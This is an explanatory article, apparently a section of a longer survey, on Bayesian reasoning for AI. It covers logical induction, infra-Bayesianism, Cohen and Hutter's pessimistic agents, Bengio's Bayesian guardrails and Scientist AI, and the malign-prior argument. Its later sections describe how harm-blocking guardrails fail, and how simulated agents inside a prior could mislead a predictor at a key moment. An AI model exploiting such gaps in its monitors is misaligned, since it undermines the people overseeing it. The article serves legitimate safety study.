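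Embedded agents can also get into trouble by knowing what they are going to do. Suppose an agent that knows its own program can take either $5 or $10, and has somehow concluded that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. It takes the $5. Since it never takes the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, where an "if" statement is always true when its first half is false. So the agent never finds out that it was wrong. Bayes's rule doesn't help, because an agent certain that it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined.

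Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random gives it real experience of the $10, but experience of acting at random can mislead it. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a job as a security guard meets an interviewer who can read people's intentions. A rare, random theft might pay off because the interviewer can't predict it, but a policy of stealing would lose the applicant the job.

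Updating itself can leave an agent worse off when others reason about the agent. In another of their examples, a player draws a high or low card and may show it to an opponent. The opponent then gives a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. A player who sees a low card does best to show it, because the loss is then zero. But an opponent who understands this will assume that a hidden card is high, so a high card costs the player $1. The average loss is therefore 50 cents. A player who never shows the card leaves the opponent at 50% and loses only 25 cents.

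Under updateless decision theory, an agent therefore follows whichever plan looked best before it saw the card. This wins the game, but it requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that might come up. That works for a Bayesian whose prior already contains every possibility, but an embedded agent has to be able to think of possibilities it hadn't considered before.

### Uncertainty about logic

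Bayes's rule also assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

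Bayesian inference assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good discussed the problem in 1950. Conditioning on observations doesn't solve it, because a reasoner can work out a digit of π just by thinking for longer, whereas it has to look to find out how a coin landed. Bayes's rule doesn't specify how beliefs should change during that thinking. An AI that plans, writes programs or predicts another program's behaviour is mostly uncertain about things it could work out by thinking for longer.

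### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the laws of probability with a weaker requirement about betting. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence as the share's market price. A slow process of deduction produces more proofs every day. Traders buy and sell shares according to fixed strategies that a computer must be able to work out in time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

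A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Each day, the possible outcomes are those that the proofs published so far still allow. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, the trader makes 50 cents on every share, and its total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

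The traders don't need to wait for proofs of the sentences they own. Suppose the published proofs show that at least one of two sentences is true, but never show which one. A trader who bought ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10. A logical inductor has to stop offering such bargains, so its prices for the two sentences eventually add up to about $1 or more.

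Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such a market:

1. List all the permitted trading strategies.
2. On day n, take the first n of them, place limits on what each can lose, and combine them into a single firm, with smaller weights for strategies further down the list.
3. Search for prices at which the firm's trades that day could earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out.

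The firm can then never make more than $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so it doesn't exploit the market. The firm holds a share of every strategy, so if any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too. Therefore, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

For step 3 to work, Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this condition, no price would work for some paradoxical sentences, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. Otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. With the condition, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist. The price of the paradoxical sentence ends up so close to 50 cents that no trader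 can tell which side it is on.

Many good properties follow, usually because a market without them would leave someone an opportunity to make money.

| Property | What a trader could do if it failed |
|---|---|
| The price of each sentence settles down | Buy whenever it is low and sell whenever it is high |
| In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability | Buy underpriced combinations of sentences and sell overpriced ones |
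| If a quick program can list sentences that all have proofs, their prices approach $1, often long before the proofs appear | Buy every sentence on the list |
| If the digits of π are hard to predict, "the nth digit is a 7" comes to cost about 10 cents | Bet on the true frequency |
| A sentence with no proof or disproof never settles at $0 or $1 | Buy more and more shares as the price approaches zero |

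Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs. A logical inductor eventually gives a claim a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its later giving that claim more than 95%, apart from some paradoxical cases.

The coin shows their advantage over a Bayesian with a short list of hypotheses. Suppose even digits of π count as heads and odd digits as tails, and no quick method predicts them. If the market kept charging 67 cents for heads, a trader could sell at that price and make about 17 cents a share on average. The trader needs no theory of π and only has to notice that the price is too high. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the reasoner will see, whereas a trader can specialize in one pattern and not trade the rest of the time.

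However, nearly all of these guarantees concern the distant future. The market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on the 23rd day. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computer can work out in general how long the prices take to become accurate. Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and it can't be directed to focus on a question that matters for a decision. They describe it as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It is more useful as evidence that a coherent account of limited reasoning is possible than as a guide to building a limited reasoner.

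### Changing beliefs without conditioning

Logical inductors change their probabilities without becoming certain of any new observation. In 2020 Demski argued that this is often rational, drawing on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called his view radical probabilism. In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes to think it is probably green. It is hard to name any statement the person is now certain of, apart from something like "I had that experience".

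Jeffrey's rule starts from the change itself. If a glance moves the probability of B to q, then

new P(A) = P(A | B) · q + P(A | not B) · (1 − q)

Suppose a shop has an 80% chance of selling a cloth today if it is green and a 40% chance if it isn't. If a glance raises the probability that the cloth is green from 50% to 70%, the probability that it sells today rises from 60% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 68%. Conditioning is the special case in which q, the new probability that the cloth is green, is 1.

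A drawback is that the result can depend on the order of the changes. Suppose two claims have a 40% chance of both being true and a 40% chance of both being false, with the remaining 20% split evenly between the two cases where only one is true. Moving the second claim to 60% and then the first to 60% leaves the second at 62.3%. In the opposite order, the first ends up at 62.3%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "virtual evidence" avoids this by specifying a likelihood ratio instead of a final probability. If each claim gets a ratio of 1.5, both end up at 65.6% in either order. Demski also recommends that people who compare opinions exchange likelihood ratios instead of probabilities, because the ratios are easier to update on. It is hard to tell how much a friend's agreement with a claim should count, but if she says she already believed it for unrelated reasons, her agreement is further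 evidence.

Jeffrey didn't regard his own rule as compulsory, and neither does Demski. Demski thinks a rational agent may adopt any new probabilities that obey the laws of probability, as long as its beliefs meet some conditions over time. The agent must not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Its probabilities should eventually settle, which the coin observer's never do, and they should be calibrated. The philosopher Simon Huttegger has defended a related position, arguing that consistency, the core of Bayesian learning, carries over to learners with much less information than Bayesians usually assume.

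Some Bayesians reply that they can already handle uncertain evidence. If a neighbour phones to say she is 99% sure that the burglar alarm went off, they can condition on the phone call, which certainly happened, and allow for how reliable she is. Demski accepts that this works when one has a model of the neighbour. It doesn't work for a logical inductor, whose new beliefs come from balancing all its traders at once. Afterwards one can always invent evidence that would have produced the same change by Bayes's rule, but only by knowing the new beliefs first.

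This freedom may be useful for alignment because a programmer could give an AI direct feedback on any claim, including claims about how to think through a problem, which are hard to present as observations to Solomonoff's reasoner. But the rules no longer separate learning from corruption well. Demski says an agent should trust its later beliefs only when they come from a good process of reasoning, and he concedes that his axioms don't supply this condition. One critic pointed out that his arguments for settling and calibration rely on logical induction, or on an agent that can tell when it is failing. Without logical induction's traders, radical probabilism is mainly a list of what a good method should achieve.

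### Planning for the worst member of a set

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced a different repair, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. They kept something like a prior over hypotheses but let each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in the set:

value(a) = the minimum, over the distributions P in the set, of the expected utility of a under P

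With several such hypotheses, it averages these worst cases, weighted by their prior probabilities.

A hypothesis can then be true without being complete, because the real world only has to fall inside one of the sets rather than match one item on the list exactly. "On each toss, the chance of heads is somewhere between one third and two thirds" is true of the fair coin, and would still be true if the chance changed from toss to toss within that range. A delivery robot could have a precise model of a café's opening hours and no model at all of the weather.

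A ticket that pays $1 on heads, and is really worth 50 cents, shows the benefit and drawback of this approach. When the Bayesian coin observer is sure that the coin favours heads, it will pay up to 67 cents, losing up to 17 cents a ticket on average. The infra-Bayesian agent with the single hypothesis above values the ticket at 33 cents, so it never overpays, but it also turns down the ticket at 40 cents. A wider set makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but the agent less willing to act on it. The agent's worst-case rule resembles the one that kept Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot out of the lava, except that the worst case here concerns how the world works instead of what people want.

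Kosoy and Appel's method of updating also tracks the utility at stake in situations that the agent now knows didn't happen. Unlike the player with the low card, an agent that made the best plan in advance therefore has no reason to abandon it as it learns more.

More recent results concern learning. In 2024 Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with a set of possible outcome distributions, while an opponent picks a distribution from the chosen option's set each time. She proved limits on how far the agent's total reward can fall below what it could have guaranteed had it known the sets from the start. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems and worked out which of them an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. These theorems show how well an agent can act without an exact model of the world, which AIXI's proofs left open, but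 not how much computation the agent would need.

### Whether the ideal is the right kind of thing

The repairs described so far keep the idea that a theory of reasoning should start from an ideal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this idea in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He objected to the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal we can use to understand less capable reasoners, such as people and realistic AI. He did not object to Bayesian statistics.

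Ngo mainly compares Solomonoff's reasoner to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists of a gigantic lookup table. If the table held the best response to every series of inputs that could arrive in the next million years, Blockhead would act like a superintelligence for that long. But nobody would study it to learn how an advanced AI thinks, because it doesn't think. Ngo argues that Solomonoff's reasoner is similar, because simulating every possible universe and throwing out those that don't fit the evidence is a different kind of activity from reasoning, even if the answers agree in the limit.

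He adds a dialogue in which someone trying to behave more like the ideal reasoner questions her Bayesian friend. She asks whether she should spend time on the possibility that a demon is deceiving her, since the ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis; whether she should work out her probabilities to many decimal places, since the ideal's are exact; and whether she should stop testing her theories by making predictions in advance, since the ideal gains nothing from doing so. Her friend says no each time. That leaves advice such as starting from base rates and updating often, which people who reject Bayesianism also give.

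One reader of Ngo's essay compared Solomonoff's reasoner to a Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build. The reader argued that its equations alone won't make a car use less petrol, but a good engine designer should know about it. Another reader credited much of his career to looking for Bayes's rule inside other people's systems. He had found an unrecognized use of the rule in a company's spelling checker, where two exponents that should have been equal were different. He traced the difference to test data that had leaked into the training data, and fixing this improved the program. The theory helped him spot the mistake, though any statistician would recognize this kind of mistake.

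The comparison with the Carnot engine works if real reasoners differ from the ideal only in degree, as real engines do. Demski and Garrabrant give reasons to doubt this. They concede that what makes a model too big to run sometimes also makes it too unlike what they want to understand. They also argue that embedded agents face problems different in kind from approximate updating. So the people who worked most closely with the ideal accept part of Ngo's objection. Ngo suspected, with less confidence, that his objection also applied to logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues say something similar about their own algorithm, which finds new theories only by running through every possible strategy.

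Ngo's later criticism, from 2024, focuses on how theories are invented. He points out that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed even one bit of usable evidence on how to unify quantum theory and gravity, they would have solved the problem many times over. (A thousand bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of about 10³⁰¹.) He argues that most of the work in science goes into building models, and Bayes's rule gives almost no guidance on how to do that. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, but this became evidence for general relativity only once Einstein had thought of it. A perfect Bayesian would have had the theory on its list from the start, so it could never make such a discovery.

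Ngo also objects to treating every claim as either true or false. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which is clearly false because the Earth has mountains. He would rather judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, although he admits that nobody knows how to define that closeness.

Defenders reply that degrees of truth don't solve these problems. If a shop is said to be "500 metres away", the useful question is how many metres the estimate is off by, and if a word is vague, a Bayesian can be uncertain about what the speaker meant. Ngo answers that the speaker may not have meant anything definite. A friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, for example, may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as human.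 The defenders say that a Bayesian model can include quantities that no physical fact would settle. In the standard model of a gas, some uncertainty about the temperature remains even for someone who knows the speed of every particle. Demski thinks self-referential sentences do require something between true and false, but he expects the resulting theory to look broadly Bayesian, as logical induction does.

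The defenders have the stronger case on this point, because they can already represent vagueness and approximation, and Ngo has no working alternative. They have less to say about where hypotheses come from. One defender agreed that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on how to build models, and claimed only that it doesn't hinder the work. Ngo still accepts Bayesianism when all the relevant hypotheses are already available and exactly one of them is true. Those conditions hold for the observer with two cafés and two possible preferences, but not for an AI that has to work out what kind of world it is in.

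## Using a Bayesian posterior to keep an AI cautious

An AI that doesn't know what kind of world it is in can still use its posterior to decide when to hold back. In the off-switch game, the robot was cautious because it was unsure what a person wanted. A separate line of work aims only for the AI to notice when its plan would be dangerous under a plausible account of the world, without having to learn human values. The computer scientist Michael Cohen co-wrote the four main papers, the first with Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and the others with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

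### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, like AIXI, starts with a prior over many models of the world. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then judges each plan using whichever of these models is worst for that plan, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does with its sets of distributions.

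Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen pond or go round it. Going round is worth 5. Crossing is worth 10 if the ice holds and 0 if it breaks.

| Model of the ice | Posterior probability | Chance that the ice breaks | Expected value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 70% | 0.1% | 9.99 |
| Patchy | 25% | 5% | 9.5 |
| Thin | 5% | 60% | 4 |

A robot that averages over the models estimates the value of crossing the ice at about 9.6, so it crosses. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.9 keeps only the first two models, and because its worst case is 9.5, it crosses too. With β = 0.99 it keeps all three models, so its worst case is 4 and it goes round.

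Pessimism discourages exploration, so a robot like this might never find out that the ice is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. Before acting, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

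Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, consider a copy of the true world model that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the odds between them. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps the copy on its list, and every plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. In symbols,

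P(the agent is never the first to cause the event) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. The guarantee is only probable because bad luck can make the true model look unlikely. But there is a limit to that bad luck. The chance that the truth's posterior ever falls below a tenth of its prior is at most one in ten, just as a gambler playing fair games has at most a one in ten chance of multiplying their money by ten.

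If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to keep models until they cover all but a hundred-millionth of its posterior. To loosen this requirement, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model starts with a high probability. If w rises close to 1, the uncovered share can be a thousand times larger. The wait doesn't help with c, because an agent watching the mentor can't distinguish the true model from a copy that has agreed with it so far.

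The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first meltdown at a power plant would also avoid being the first to cure a disease, if the cure is as easy to describe as the meltdown. This drawback arises because the method doesn't require anyone to define "bad". The mentor can still take such a step, but must then know which new things are worth doing.

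The proofs assume realizability, meaning that the agent's list includes the truth about both the world and the mentor. They also assume that the models on the list can recognize the event with limited computing power, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The performance results apply to the distant future, and computing the agent's policy is feasible only when the models are very simple.

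### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues used the same idea to check another AI's actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before the AI acts, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. The real probability depends on which hypothesis is true, which is unknown.

The problem is like that of a committee whose members have different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote will miss the danger if that member is outnumbered. The most worried member's estimate of the danger is at least as high as the correct member's, so it is a safe upper limit. When some theories fit better than others, the guardrail can exclude a worried member whose theory has become implausible enough.

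Suppose the three hypotheses about the ice started with equal priors, the evidence has moved their probabilities to 70%, 25% and 5%, and the robot's owner accepts a risk of up to 10%.

| How the guardrail estimates the risk | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 4.3% | Cross |
| Hypothesis with the largest posterior × harm | 60% | Go round |
| Worst plausible hypothesis, α = 0.1 | 5% | Cross |
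| Worst plausible hypothesis, α = 0.04 | 60% | Go round |

In the second row, the products are 0.0007 for thick ice, 0.0125 for patchy ice and 0.03 for thin ice, so the guardrail uses the estimate for thin ice. If better measurements move the posterior to 99% for thick ice, 0.99% for patchy ice and 0.01% for thin ice, thick ice has the largest product and the estimate drops to 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate eventually stops being too low if the observations are independent samples from an unchanging source. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, and it doesn't apply to an AI whose actions affect what it sees next, because that AI's observations aren't independent.

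The last two rows don't need that condition. The guardrail goes through the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the running total, including its own. Thin ice has a probability of 5% and the running total is 100%, so the guardrail keeps it when α is 0.04 and drops it when α is 0.1. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true hypothesis and the guardrail's estimate is never too low. This again follows from the gambler's limit. With priors of one third, α = 0.1 gives a guarantee of only about 70%, and α = 0.04 gives about 88%. A 99% guarantee needs an α below 0.0033, and with an α that small, a hypothesis with a probability of half a percent can still stop the robot.

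Bengio and colleagues measured this over-caution in a game with ten options. The player had to infer which of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determined the payoffs, and a payoff above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail. Guardrails with a small α prevented most explosions by forbidding almost everything, so the player earned little. Those with an α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the worst-case rule did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging over the posterior. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule in practice, although averaging lacks the guarantee.

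Small risks also added up in the game. Even a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%, because 25 moves with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Keeping several hypotheses also helps with an identifiability problem. "Harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't show which of them the AI should avoid. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both hypotheses and blocks any action that is too risky under either one.

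None of this works unless the list of hypotheses includes the true one. Suppose a warm spring has weakened the ice in the middle of the pond, and no hypothesis allows for springs. Measurements near the shore all fit thick ice, so the posterior favors thick ice everywhere and the guardrail calculates a risk of 0.1%. The worst hypothesis on the list gives an upper limit on the risk only if it predicts at least as much risk as there really is. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong before they take a risk.

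### A scientist instead of an agent

A guardrail needs a model of the world at least as good as that of the AI it checks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which is intended to meet this requirement without becoming another agent that needs checking. Its world model generates theories and weights them by how well they explain the data, with a prior that favours short ones. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The system has no goals and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

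Proponents of this approach argue that ordinary training encourages overconfidence, because a network is not penalized for assigning all its probability to one of two theories that explain the data equally well. A Bayesian system keeps both theories, and it can do the same with interpretations of its instructions. If a safety rule has two plausible readings, the system can reject an action that is dangerous under at least one of them.

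The system also treats text differently than a language model does, since a language model learns to write what people write. If a web page contains the claim X, the system records "someone wrote X". It treats the truth of X as one possible cause of the text, along with the author's motives, and can separately estimate the probability that X is true. This is inverse planning applied to authors.

Calculating the average exactly would require summing over every theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate it. They think the world model could be fairly small, since it is often easier to describe how something works than to answer questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on one page, but playing it well takes a large network. The world model could also generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine, so more computing power would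 bring the machine's answers closer to the correct probabilities.

The harder problem is finding the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can measure the height where they stand and guess where other peaks might be, but can't be sure they have found them all. A network that misses a good theory will give it too little probability, which for a guardrail has the same effect as leaving the theory out. They suggest at least including every theory that human scientists have proposed, estimating the network's errors, and setting a stricter limit when the errors are large. As of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant training methods only on short theories in particular fields.

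### The formal argument of 2026

A neural network trained to be an honest predictor might not become one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, Bengio's AI safety nonprofit, argue formally that this failure is unlikely. The network is trained to match the posterior Pₙ, which is the prior updated on a fixed set of n records. The argument depends on how the developers prepare those records and on what they allow to influence training.

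They call the preparation contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a named source made at a certain time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards, and the predictor would have to judge whether that is true. During training, whenever the predictor explains why someone made a claim, it has to consider whether the claim is true. This is meant to teach it to answer questions about the world, not only about what people say.

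The other requirement is that training must not reward or penalize the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor can learn to forecast those effects, and the developers can include the observed outcomes in the data for a later predictor. But they can't favor one version over another because its answers led to better results in the world, even if those results were less harmful.

More than one forecast can be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome. If a forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but if the forecaster announces that the bank is sound, it may survive. A predictor that preferred one outcome could pick the forecast that brings it about and still be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to ordinary code around the predictor, and people can inspect the criteria this code follows.

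That code also contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by α or more, compared with giving no answer. Suppose the harm has a 1% chance if the system gives no answer and a 2% chance if it answers. The log-odds rise by 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer.

The theorem is about predictors that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail, because their answers together raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit. At every stage of training,

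P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

R and C are defined by sorting all possible predictors into groups with about the same training error. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

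The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definitions of C and R. The result matters only if both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

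The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative. Independence is unlikely, since one misunderstanding can produce thousands of errors. If 1% of predictors didn't understand that a long run of flattering messages can do harm, they might misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the fraction of dangerous predictors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the errors lined up with directions in which predictors vary a lot anyway. They note that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. Testers could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small.

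The theorem defines danger by Pₙ, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, such as the spring under the ice, a predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly can approve a harmful action and still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the data reveal the relevant hazards is a separate question. They also have to assume that Pₙ itself is safe behind the guardrail. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a limit of 0.5 per answer, but if their effects add up, they would raise a 1% risk to about 36%.

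The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it and reports no experiments. The approach also needs some human judgment about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their approach can work with a less robust definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the predictor can use several interpretations of it at once.

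### Hypotheses that contain agents

In 2016, Christiano raised a stranger objection about the Solomonoff prior over programs. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using programs like theirs to make predictions. If they cared about the result, they could make their program's output match that person's observations until an important moment, then give a misleading prediction. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a longer version of the argument.

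*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of prediction where this would matter. People ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought, and immediately act on the answer. Anyone who could influence the prediction could influence what the people relying on it do.

As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, no amount of data can change the relative probability of two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. If the misleading program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, it remains 1,024 times as probable until it misleads. The argument therefore depends on whether misleading programs really are shorter. They might be, because an honest program has to specify our universe and where in it the observations come from, while the beings in a misleading program can work out which observations are worth imitating.

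Some writers have doubted this argument. Cole Wyeth writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he used to see no attack here. He thought that if the best available reasoning gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners interfere, people should take that seriously too. He has since partly changed his mind. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument never made sense to them. One issue in the discussion of that essay is that the simulated beings run inside one of the predictor's hypotheses, so they have to understand the predictor with less computation than it takes to run it. A defender of the argument replies that this is common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others.

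The objection matters for Scientist AI because its prior also favours short theories. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied that a system with limited computing power will tend to reject theories that need more calculation than the data require. This is a good reason to doubt that a practical system would consider a theory containing a civilization, but they said that the threat needed more research. The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can describe malicious agents without being one. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, the predictor would expect harm from it, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This works when the hypothesis correctly predicts the agent's harmful acts, but not for Christiano's agents, whose hypothesis predicts that a harmful action is safe. The error would then be in Pₙ itself, and the theorem provides no way to detect it.

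The worst-case rule from 2024 offers more protection. Suppose the honest hypothesis gives an action a 90% chance of harm, and a misleading hypothesis that is 1,024 times likelier gives it none. Averaging the two puts the risk at about 0.09%. A guardrail with α = 0.0005 keeps both hypotheses and reports the higher risk, 90%. Adding a misleading hypothesis can never lower this maximum, but it can raise it. At that setting, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand can block a harmless action by predicting disaster.
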